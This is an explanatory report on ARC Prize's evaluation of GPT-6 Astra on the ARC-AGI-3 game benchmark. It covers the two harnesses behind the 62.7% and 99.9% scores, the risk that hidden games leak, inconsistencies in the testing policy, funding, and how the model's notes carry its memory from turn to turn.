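# ARC Prize's provider-neutral test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

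## What ARC Prize tested and what it reported

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or test, that has AI systems play turn-based computer games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, launched it on 25 March 2026. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results. It reported two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same unpublished games. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, but used different software to connect the model to the games. This changed how much of the model's earlier work was available to it on later turns.

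François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded ARC Prize in April 2024, and Greg Kamradt is its president. Individuals, foundations and AI labs fund the organization, so its independence matters when it tests a lab's flagship product. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises to disclose all donors and to give sponsors no privileged access to unpublished games and no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

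The series began in 2019 with static puzzles in which the test taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept that format and made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3 is the first version in which the test taker acts and watches what happens. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the series is meant to measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as a system's ability to learn every skill that a person can, and to do it "as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize counts moves because this definition includes efficiency, so a model that wins only after long trial and error earns little credit.

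At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The best of the four models in the technical report, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The human score means that people can solve every game, though not that every person can. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it.

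### A game from the player's side

The games have deliberately meaningless names that give no hints about how to play. One of the published games, for example, is called ls20. The player starts with a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees the coloured grid in a browser, while a model receives it as text, with a number from 0 to 15 for each cell. No caption explains the shapes. The designers also avoided letters, digits, familiar icons such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

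ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of its developer documentation, lists eight controls. Four correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, and a fifth has an effect that varies from game to game, such as rotating or attaching something. The others are a click on a chosen cell, an undo and a reset. Each game offers only some of these. The player is told which ones are available but not what they do, and in games that allow clicking, nothing marks the cells that respond. The game doesn't change until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

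ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes ls20 as a game in which the player must move a symbol across a map to a matching object, transforming it several times on the way. New players aren't told this and have to discover it. They use their first moves to find out what the controls do and which parts of the picture matter, and only later carry out a plan. Other games work differently. In vc33 the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights, and in ft09 the player matches patterns, with no character to move.

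The design rules in *ARC-AGI-3* require every game to have at least six levels, which the player takes in order. The first is easy and takes the place of instructions. ARC Prize calculated that random play wins the first level of ls20 one time in 355. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player who has forgotten a rule from level two will struggle by level five. Most people who finish a game need only minutes and remember the rules as they play, but a language model retains them only if someone gives it a way to do so.

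### How one model can have two memories

GPT-6 Astra is a language model, a neural network trained to take in text and produce text. ARC Prize uses it through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive replies. When answering a request, the model can use only its training and the text it is given. Any information it needs from earlier turns must therefore be included with the new request, either because the tester's software resends it or because OpenAI's servers store it and add it.

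The context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, limits how much can come back. It is measured in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. These games fill it quickly. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so a hundred turns produce more than 400,000 cell values, not counting the model's own text.

Before they reply, models like Astra also generate private reasoning, which is working text that users normally cannot read. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of it the model produces. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

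The harness is the software that passes each new grid to the model, sends the model's chosen action to the game, and controls what information from earlier turns is available to the model.

Suppose a game shows a yellow button and a blue bar. On turn five, the model concludes in its private reasoning that clicking the button shortens the bar by one cell, and that the bar needs to be three cells shorter. Its visible reply is just the click. One harness discards the private reasoning, so on turn six the model receives only the old grids, its old click and the new grid, and has to work out its conclusion again. A note in the visible reply, such as "button shortens bar, two more", would have avoided this. Another harness keeps the private reasoning available, so the same network, in the same game and board position, can simply click again.

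ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal setup that works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The second setup, the Provider Adapter, uses the features that the model's own provider built for long tasks. For Astra these are retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available from one request to the next, and compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter representation so that the model can continue. Five weeks before the Astra launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described trying the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and urged evaluators to switch them on.

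### The results of 3 September

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, both of which ARC Prize called state of the art. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness at max effort, which cost $26,098, and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter at high effort, which cost $18,817. Both scores come from the Semi-Private set, 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish but must send through a company's API to test that company's models.

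Both percentages are efficiency scores, not shares of games won. They compare the number of actions Astra used on each level with the number a typical tested person needed. The two headline runs differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, because ARC Prize picked the best of the six effort settings under each harness. The difference in effort accounts for very little of the gap, since the Provider Adapter score was 98.6% at max effort.

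The higher-scoring run cost less, averaging about $342 a game over 55 games, compared with about $475 for the other. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for any single evaluation on the Semi-Private set. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contain a similar limit on which systems it displays. ARC Prize gave no reason for the exception in its announcement.

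ARC Prize also posted a shorter summary on X that day, which *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces. In it, ARC Prize wrote that Astra "scores 63% on ARC-AGI-3, 99% via a new provider adapter harness", naming a harness only for the higher score. It also wrote that Astra beat human performance on 96% of levels, again without naming a harness. According to the full announcement, that comparison comes from the Provider Adapter at max effort, so it belongs with the near-perfect scores rather than the 63%.

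Other versions of these numbers are circulating because people rounded them or reported them in haste. Chollet, for instance, gave the Standard harness score as 66% in a post, but the published table has 62.7%. The technology news site TNW noted the discrepancy in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's latest model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider adapter.

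### What OpenAI published

In the opening paragraph of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", the only figure the post gives for Astra on this benchmark. OpenAI repeats the score in a results table, with a footnote saying that it used its "responses API harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. A later copy of the post has the same figure and footnote.

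OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote, but readers could not tell how large its effect was because neither the table nor the footnote includes the 62.7% score. The table is also misleading because it lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which, as TNW pointed out, came from the Standard harness. Under that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without a caveat. Some reporters avoided this mistake on launch day. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, gave both of Astra's scores in the opening paragraph and named the harness for each.

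The figure had also changed shortly before publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. An OpenAI spokesperson called such adjustments normal. When Forlini asked, the company also acknowledged both of ARC Prize's results, 99.9% with the more powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's max-effort result under the Provider Adapter, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one ARC Prize run with a better one. That would fit the rule in its post that scores are the maximum at any effort.

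### Whether the result amounts to AGI

Because the benchmark has "AGI" in its name and Astra scored 99.9%, some people were bound to conclude that the model was AGI. OpenAI did not say so in the launch post, but its own Greg Brockman had, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, was already disputing his claims. Marcus thought the result was impressive but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

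ARC Prize's announcement described Astra as a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Knoop said separately that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have deterministic rules, fixed goals, small grids and only a handful of controls. Under the foundation's definition, an AGI must be able to learn any skill a person can, and most of those skills are very different from playing a game like ls20.

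## The hidden games and the rules that protect them

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play or download the 25 games in the Public set. Both of Astra's headline scores come from the Semi-Private set, which has 55 unpublished games. The other 55 games form the fully private set, which ARC Prize keeps for its prize competition and shares with only a few partners. Hidden games outnumber public ones by more than four to one, a reversal from ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public tasks for every private one.

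ARC Prize hides the games because it wants to know how a player copes with unfamiliar rules, and developers can prepare a system for any game they have seen. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the Public set by replaying human moves. Bedi (2026) reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* on 25 August, shortly before ARC Prize published Astra's results, that an agent built on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 Public levels. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals GPT-5.6 had written. ARC Prize keeps Public scores off its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for those games.

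The fully private set would be safer still, but ARC Prize can't use it for a model like Astra, which runs only on servers that OpenAI controls. ARC Prize has to send Astra every grid to get a move back. Competition entrants submit their programs to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, so the games don't have to go to the entrants. Tufa Labs, which won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, used a small open-source language model that it could submit this way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, calls the fully private set "theoretically free from leakage", which ARC Prize can't promise for games it sends to another company.

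### How hidden games could leak

A company that kept the grids and replies from a test could train its next model on them, or have its engineers study the games and build practice versions. How much it could learn depends on how far the model got, because a player sees level five only after winning level four. Tests of early models revealed little of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on the Semi-Private set and, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Even in the Public games, 66 of the 183 levels were never reached by any of the five models in a Stanford University dataset on ARC-AGI-3.

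To score 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra had to finish practically every level, so nearly the whole Semi-Private set has now passed through OpenAI's servers. This matters more for later OpenAI models than for GPT-6 Astra itself. OpenAI's best earlier score was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, so even a complete record of that test would probably have lacked many of the later levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in November, came after the exposure. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore more convincing as a result on unseen games, although the timing isn't evidence of a leak.

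ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the test material. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model looking for help could send details of a hidden game to other websites. If a company breaks the rules, ARC Prize can withdraw its results and bar it from future tests. These measures guard against careless storage and give companies a reason to keep their word, but ARC Prize can't see what happens on the companies' servers, and it acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time".

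It is also unclear what retention means for the Provider Adapter, which is meant to keep reasoning available between requests. In OpenAI's own version of the setup, each request includes the ID of the previous response, which suggests that the company's servers store something at least until the game ends. This could be compatible with an agreement to delete everything afterwards, but the policy doesn't explain how the agreement applies.

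ARC Prize also plans to replace the benchmark about once a year. This protects future tests because companies won't already have logs from the new games, but it can't correct a score that is already public.

A company can also prepare for hidden games without seeing any of them. It can have a model invent many similar tasks, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it believes this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, intentionally or not. As an example, it describes giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or what colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, but plenty of that is public, so the example doesn't show that hidden puzzles leaked.

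ARC-AGI-3's hidden games have mostly different mechanics from the Public ones, which is meant to make practice less useful. Among commercial APIs, ARC Prize also tests only those earning more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many customers has to build models that work well generally. This seems a weak safeguard, since a large company could build such models and still train them for the benchmark.

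### Are the Public games easier or harder?

ARC Prize looks for overfitting, meaning preparation for particular games that doesn't carry over to new ones, by comparing models' scores on the Public and Semi-Private sets. Interpreting the difference requires knowing which set is harder to begin with, and ARC Prize has given contradictory accounts. In its April 2026 technical report, it calls the Public games "intentionally easier for both humans and AI" and the hidden games significantly more difficult. In the version of its testing policy online in November 2026, it calls the Public set harder than the Semi-Private set and expects models to score higher on the Semi-Private games.

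The available scores support the technical report's statement that ARC Prize designed the Public games to be easier. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the Public set and 1.5% on the Semi-Private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which repeats that statement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the Public set when OpenAI ran it with ARC Prize's official harness, compared with 7.8% on the leaderboard.

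ARC Prize doesn't explain the reversal in its policy. Someone may have written the sentence the wrong way round, or stronger models may have changed ARC Prize's view of the games. A weak model gets most of its points on early levels, while a strong model's score depends on the hardest games, and some Public games are hard. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across the whole Public set, people won 145 of 342 attempts. ARC Prize's human dataset covers only the Public games, so it can't show whether people find the Public or the Semi-Private set harder.

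Astra's Public score would help too, but ARC Prize didn't report it separately in its announcement. It ran Astra on both sets and combined them when it compared the speed and token use of the two harnesses.

Without knowing which set is harder, it is difficult to tell an innocent result from a suspicious one. Suppose a model scores 70% on the Public games and 60% on the Semi-Private games. If the Public games are naturally ten points easier, nothing is wrong. If they are ten points harder, the model has done 20 points better on the published games than it should have, and its developer may have trained on them. The same uncertainty affects how ARC Prize should read changes over time:

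| Starting point | If developers train on Public games | If Semi-Private games leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public set easier | The gap widens | The gap narrows |
| Public set harder | The gap narrows | The gap widens |

ARC Prize's policy is to treat a narrowing gap between Public and Semi-Private scores as a possible sign that the Semi-Private games have been exposed. That interpretation is right if the Public set is easier. If the Public set is harder, as ARC Prize states in the same policy, a narrowing gap would instead suggest training on the Public games.

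For systems that outside developers submit for verification, ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points in either direction between scores on the Public and hidden games, compared with three for ARC-AGI-2. At low scores, this margin allows a large relative gap. A system that scored 1.5% on the hidden games, as Opus 4.8 did, could score up to 16.5% on the Public ones and still pass.

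ARC Prize can learn almost nothing from comparing the two sets when scores are near the top of the scale, because a model that had mastered this kind of game and one that had memorized the answers would both score close to 100% on both sets. Many recent models score close to that. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Astra's Standard harness scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a comparison with the Public set under that harness could still be informative.

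Astra's drop under the Standard harness is some evidence against memorization. If the model had learned the solutions in training, it should have been able to use them under either harness, but it lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on visible notes.

### Who pays, and who has a say

In *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, ARC Prize (2025) said that five AI labs were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3. The money was for more and better games, technical infrastructure and outreach to researchers.

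One version of the donor list, on ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* page, has Google at the top with $100,000 and doesn't include OpenAI. The policy requires ARC Prize to disclose all donors, but this list includes an anonymous $2,500 donor and gives no amount for the investment firm a16z.

The same page offers selected donors places in advisory groups that contribute to "next-gen benchmark criteria", and says significant contributors may be invited to join the board. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's promise that sponsors get no special influence over the benchmarks. These roles wouldn't let a donor change Astra's score, but they could give one a say in what the next benchmark measures.

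Labs can also give ARC Prize free use of their models, as long as they attach no conditions and ARC Prize discloses the gift. This could be worth more than a donation. At the retail prices ARC Prize published, Astra's 12 runs on the Semi-Private set cost about $359,000, or half the total of the donations with stated amounts on that donor list. ARC Prize didn't say in its announcement whether it paid this bill or OpenAI provided credits.

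A company can influence a test without sponsoring it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI complained about the harness in July, Chollet said there had been "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models. ARC Prize and OpenAI cooperated more closely in 2024, when ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of computing power "at OpenAI's direction" and presented the results at an OpenAI event with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. ARC Prize disclosed both facts in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Some contact is unavoidable because a tester needs the company's help to use an unreleased model properly. With Astra, ARC Prize limited the effect of OpenAI's preferences by also publishing the Standard harness scores.

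Under the policy, board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs at any lab whose models ARC Prize tests. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. ARC Prize's announcement names five people, including Chollet and Knoop, who reviewed the Astra post before publication. It doesn't mention disclosures or recusals, so readers can't tell whether anyone had an interest to declare.

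The academic panel provides less supervision than ARC Prize first suggested. In November 2025 the foundation introduced four academics as "independent validators" who would audit its testing process. The current policy lists only three of them: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. It no longer includes Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA. ARC Prize now describes the panel's work as only a high-level review. The panel may have examined the Astra test, but the policy did not require it to.

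### What outsiders can check

The publication deadline is the easiest rule to check. When ARC Prize tests a model before its release, it must publish the results within 30 days of the release, and it published Astra's the same day. ARC Prize also broke its own spending cap, according to the costs it published. Its open-source testing code includes each model's configuration, with the reasoning effort, token limits and any tools the model could use.

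Replays show every move in a run, along with the model's notes. In the Public game s5i5, for instance, a reader can go to frame 219, find Astra's plan for lengthening and shortening the coloured mechanisms, and check whether its next moves follow it. A reader with the full set of Public replays, ARC Prize's human data and its scoring formula could also calculate the Public score missing from the announcement.

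ARC Prize can't publish replays of the Semi-Private games without revealing the games, so outsiders have only total scores for the runs that produced the 62.7% and 99.9% results. They can't check whether ARC Prize counted the moves correctly, or look for signs that Astra already knew a game, such as a perfect first level with no exploration.

Anyone with access to Astra can repeat the test on the Public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains how to run the testing code, which records each game and saves a scorecard on ARC Prize's server. Running all 25 Public games would cost about $12,000 under the Standard harness and $8,600 under the Provider Adapter, if they cost as much per game as the hidden ones did in the headline runs. A similar result would suggest that ARC Prize's setup works as described and that the model on sale performs like the one ARC Prize tested. The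 check will be less useful for later models, because their developers can train them on the growing number of published solutions.

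## How the Standard harness runs a game

GPT-6 Astra plays an ARC-AGI-3 game one request at a time, so its score depends partly on what the Standard harness includes in each request.

### One turn, from grid to grid

The harness starts a game by sending a reset command to ARC Prize's game server. The server returns the first frame, a single state of the 64 by 64 grid. Later actions can return several frames, because some trigger a short animation, such as an object sliding across the screen. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *VISTA* that the harness passes the model up to seven frames per action. They built their own visual harness at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and compared it with ARC Prize's.

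The harness writes out each frame as rows of numbers and adds the model's current level. The request to Astra doesn't include the score or any warning that wasted moves lower it. OpenAI pointed out in July that ARC Prize doesn't tell models how it will score them.

Han and colleagues put one grid at roughly 4,000 tokens as numbers and about 308 as an image. When they kept ARC Prize's harness but replaced the numbers with images, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Public set rose from 13.33% to 47.32%. ARC Prize had argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that the text format wasn't limiting models, since Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game once researchers gave it a specially written harness. The two findings are compatible. In the MIT team's own, much richer harness, text grids worked about as well as images, so a strong model can evidently read them. Text grids seem to lower scores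 more in a minimal harness, perhaps because they leave less room for the history of the game. Han and colleagues didn't test Astra, so the size of the effect on its score is unknown.

Each request also contains a system prompt, a standing instruction from the tester. The version ARC Prize published for the March launch has five short sentences. It tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, asks for the exact action it wants to take, and explains that the harness will play the final action in the reply. The last sentence is "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." ARC Prize gives no advice about exploring, keeping track of rules or using fewer moves.

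Astra then reasons privately, for as long as its effort setting and token limit allow, and writes a visible reply. The harness has to get exactly one action out of that reply. It accepts two formats, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the developer guide to the testing code. The model can write ordinary text that includes the name of an available action, such as ACTION3. Or it can use JSON, a common notation for structured data, in which pressing the first control looks like this:

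`{"actions": [{"action_type": "ACTION1"}]}`

A click is ACTION6 and also needs a position. The model gives x and y as whole numbers from 0 to 63, because the grid has 64 cells each way and the count starts at zero:

`{"actions": [{"action_type": "ACTION6", "x": 49, "y": 18}]}`

ARC Prize's announcement doesn't mention which format Astra used.

If a JSON reply is invalid, for instance because a click has no coordinates, the harness prompts the model again instead of searching the reply for an action name. That seems wise, since a reply that wrongly listed two actions would contain both names, and the harness might play the one intended for later. A retry takes time and tokens but doesn't count as a move, because ARC Prize counts only the actions that reach the game.

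Retries don't always help. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) ran modified copies of the harness with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two attempts at one game ended after the model gave four unusable replies in a row. Unusable replies in the study were either empty or called a tool the harness had never offered. Both attempts used a variant that summarized old turns, so they don't show how often retries fail under the Standard harness.

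The harness sends each valid action to the game server. The server applies the action, runs the game forward until the grid is stable again, and returns the new frame or frames. If the player has lost, the server accepts only a reset. A reset normally restarts just the current level. But if the player hasn't acted since the level began, it restarts the whole game, so a model that sends two resets in a row loses its progress on every level it has won.

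The harness also sends the server a copy of the model's output for the record, trimming long text to keep the package within 16 kilobytes. It saves the full reply in a recording on the tester's computer. The server adds the run to an online scorecard, which links to a replay.

The cycle repeats until the model wins the game, reaches ARC Prize's limit on actions for a level, or runs out of time. Lencevicius kept the benchmark's 12-hour limit, and two of his four counted Standard harness runs reached it. In one, Gemini took a median of 176 seconds to reply and had made only 214 moves when time ran out. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't include a breakdown of how Astra's unfinished games ended, so it's unclear whether slow replies lowered its score.

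### What the model can still see on the next turn

For the next move, the harness adds the new frame to the conversation and resends the conversation, which includes earlier grids and the model's earlier visible replies but not its private reasoning. OpenAI thought this omission was why GPT-5.6 Sol kept having to work out the game again.

The conversation also has a maximum length. In the harness OpenAI described, the oldest messages are dropped once the total passes 175,000 characters, which is called rolling truncation. In a game long enough to pass that limit, the model can see only the most recent part.

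The harness can show the model roughly 40 grids at once, based on OpenAI's statement that its models read these grids at about one token per character and the MIT estimate of 4,000 tokens a grid. If every action produced seven frames, those grids would cover only six actions. Han and colleagues give a human reference of 17,135 actions for the 25 Public games, or about 94 for each of the 183 levels. A model that played at that pace would no longer see the start of an average level even before it was halfway through. By level five, it would see no grids from level one, where the game introduced its basic rules.

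The harness sets this limit, and current models can read more. The MIT researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in their own harness with up to 780,000 tokens of context. It did no better than with 200,000 and used more than three times as many tokens per game. But their harness gave the model notes and a searchable store of old frames, which the Standard harness doesn't, and a model without those aids has more to lose from a short window.

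With rolling truncation, the harness removes only as much as it must, so the model spends most of a long game with a nearly full context window. OpenAI also objected to this, saying it can slightly impair the model's performance.

Truncation can also raise costs. AI companies charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, because their servers can reuse earlier work. When the harness drops the oldest turns, the beginning changes and much of the discount disappears. Lencevicius measured this in short artificial tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra. Keeping only recent turns cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as keeping everything, even though the model processed fewer tokens. This may be one reason Astra's best Standard run cost more than its best Provider Adapter run, although the runs also differed in other ways.

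### Notes have to be copied to survive

In its launch prompt, ARC Prize tells the model that its whole reply will carry over. ARC Prize's September announcement describes the Standard harness as letting a model carry forward "notes it chooses to keep". These notes are part of the model's visible replies. Lencevicius, who worked with the September code, describes no separate notepad protected from truncation. A note is lost when the reply containing it drops out of the conversation, unless the model has written it again.

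The harness carries the model's entire reply to the next turn, but the reply doesn't include the private reasoning and is eventually dropped. The model can therefore choose what to keep only by deciding what to write. If it learns on level one that a yellow button shortens a blue bar, it has to copy that fact from reply to reply for as long as it might be useful.

This is hard because the model must guess what it will need. In the artificial tasks, Lencevicius showed GPT-6 Luna a fact early and asked for it later, with ten answers to choose from. When the fact had dropped out of view and Luna could not look it up, it was right 7.5% of the time, close to guessing. Its success rate rose to 28.5% when he added a sentence from ARC Prize's September prompt that invites the model to write down whatever it wants to carry forward. Luna's notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of the episodes, but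 it answered correctly in all of those, so its remaining errors came when it had not written the fact down.

When Luna could look the fact up again, it got all 200 episodes right despite truncation, but needed an extra step. ARC-AGI-3 games fall between this case and one where the fact can't be recovered. A player who forgets what a button does can usually press it again to find out, but that uses a move and may disturb the board. A score based on move counts therefore penalizes forgetting even when the model recovers.

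### Astra's shorthand

Astra dealt with this problem by writing notes that look like a cross between algebra and computer code. ARC Prize says that other models do something similar, but that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. ARC Prize quotes several of them in its announcement. It doesn't say which harness produced each one, but it introduces them as strategy notes that Astra chose to carry forward, which matches its description of the Standard harness.

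Two of the examples come from frame 219 of s5i5, the Public game with adjustable coloured mechanisms. Part of the note reads "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". According to ARC Prize, it records the level, a rotation index and the lengths of the mechanisms. L8 is level eight. The hub seems to be a rotating piece, and q2 is Astra's own label for its current position. "(8↓)" probably means that the part in colour 8 points down. Astra names colours by number because it receives them as numbers. "14=1" means that the colour-14 mechanism has a length of one.

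A model could, in principle, recover most of this from the next grid. But the grid is 4,096 unlabeled numbers, so the model would have to work out which cells belong to the hub, which way the hub is facing, and where each arm begins and ends. Astra had already done that in its private reasoning, which the harness was about to discard, and the note saves the result. Astra made up the label q2, which isn't in the grid, so the arrow beside it is a useful reminder of what the label means.

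Another part of the note gives a plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The colour-8 mechanism has to grow to length three, the colour-10 mechanism has to retract to two, and then the colour-8 mechanism has to shrink to one. This plan would be lost without the note. After the first step, the grid shows a colour-8 mechanism of length three, but not that this length is temporary or that Astra lengthened the piece on purpose. A model without the plan could easily take the length for a mistake and undo it. The plan lets Astra compare the lengths in the grid with the listed steps and see which step comes next.

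At frame 235 of the same game, Astra recorded the controls as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". The minus and plus signs appear to mean shorten and lengthen. The numbers in brackets are click positions in the 0 to 63 coordinates that the action format uses, so Astra can copy them into its next action. The JSON click shown earlier, at x 49 and y 18, would press the rotate control. A model that lost this line might have to find the buttons again by trial and error.

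At frame 708 of wa30, another Public game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". P is the player's position, and "empty" means that the player isn't carrying anything. Astra must have restarted the turn count by then, probably at the beginning of a level or a new attempt. A turn count can help because a single grid doesn't necessarily show how many turns have passed. If something in the game happens on a schedule, a player without a counter could know where everything is and still move at the wrong moment.

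By frame 219 of s5i5, a window of about 40 grids would no longer have contained most of the seven earlier levels. Astra could recover what it had learned from them only from its notes or its reading of the current grid. The shorthand saves hardly any space, since a 100-character note takes up only about a fortieth as much room as one grid. It more likely helps because a short, exact line is easy to repeat every turn and hard to misread.

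Notes can also preserve mistakes. In its study of earlier models, ARC Prize described how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did. The level was forgiving enough for the theory to work. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets based on the same theory and never recovered. In cd82, it noticed within six steps that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two facts into a plan. Better memory wouldn't have fixed either failure. Astra's notes are useful because they include what to do next and the rules in them appear to be right.

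### What ARC Prize keeps the same for every model

At launch, ARC Prize said it would use the same system prompt for every official run so that it could compare models directly. Every run also uses the same text grids, controls and rule of one action per reply, with no added tools. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize doesn't let a model run code or search the web by default, and it promises to state any exception in the model's configuration file. It can't rule out that a company's servers use their own tools behind the API, which it has described as a black box.

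The Standard harness doesn't let Astra run code, so the model has to plan by reasoning alone and save the results as text. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that lets the model write and run programs. There, in the maze game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, then a fourth to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG runs as a measure of the model and its tools together, and keeps them separate from the two headline scores.

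The configuration file contains the settings that may differ between models, namely the model's name, reasoning effort and token limits. ARC Prize supplies configurations for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and for others through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models.

Token limits matter because private reasoning counts towards a model's output. In the Lencevicius study, Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes used its entire limit of 8,192 tokens on reasoning when asked to summarize a game, and returned an empty reply. The Standard harness has no summary step, and the study's limit for choosing an action was eight times larger. But the same failure could affect any model whose limit is too low for its effort setting, and a configuration problem would then look like poor play.

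### Which version of the harness ran Astra?

ARC Prize keeps the harness in a public repository, where each saved version, or commit, has its own identifier. Its announcement refers readers to the repository, but neither the announcement nor the testing policy specifies which commit ran Astra. It's therefore unclear which version was used and whether earlier models ran on the same one.

The closest known version is commit 4ca00e6, which Lencevicius used. It dates from 21 September, more than two weeks after ARC Prize published Astra's results. Its main workings match what OpenAI described in July, including dropping old turns above 175,000 characters and not returning the private reasoning. Astra's runs fell between those dates or close to them, so it would be surprising if they had worked differently.

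The September version of the prompt contains a sentence that the launch version doesn't: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". The launch prompt said that models' replies would carry over but, unlike the new sentence, didn't suggest using them as a memory. ARC Prize could have added the sentence before or after testing Astra. ARC Prize's phrase about notes the model "chooses to keep" fits the new prompt well, but it also fairly describes the old one.

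Some indirect evidence suggests that the sentence was already there. Lencevicius compared his setup with ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and listed two known differences, a request for summaries of the model's thinking and an extra way of retrying failed connections. He didn't list the prompt as a difference. ARC Prize's results page gives Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 the same date, 2 September. If ARC Prize tested both models at about that time, it probably used the same prompt for both. But the date may refer to the models' release, and the Gemini runs could have come later in the month.

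Even less is documented about earlier models. ARC Prize says that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used the same standard setup. It also used a special "analysis mode" to get GPT-5.5 to explain its moves, but the model's official score didn't come from that mode. The July scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Anthropic's Opus 5 predate the announcement of the two harnesses, and ARC Prize didn't say in that announcement whether it had rerun either model.

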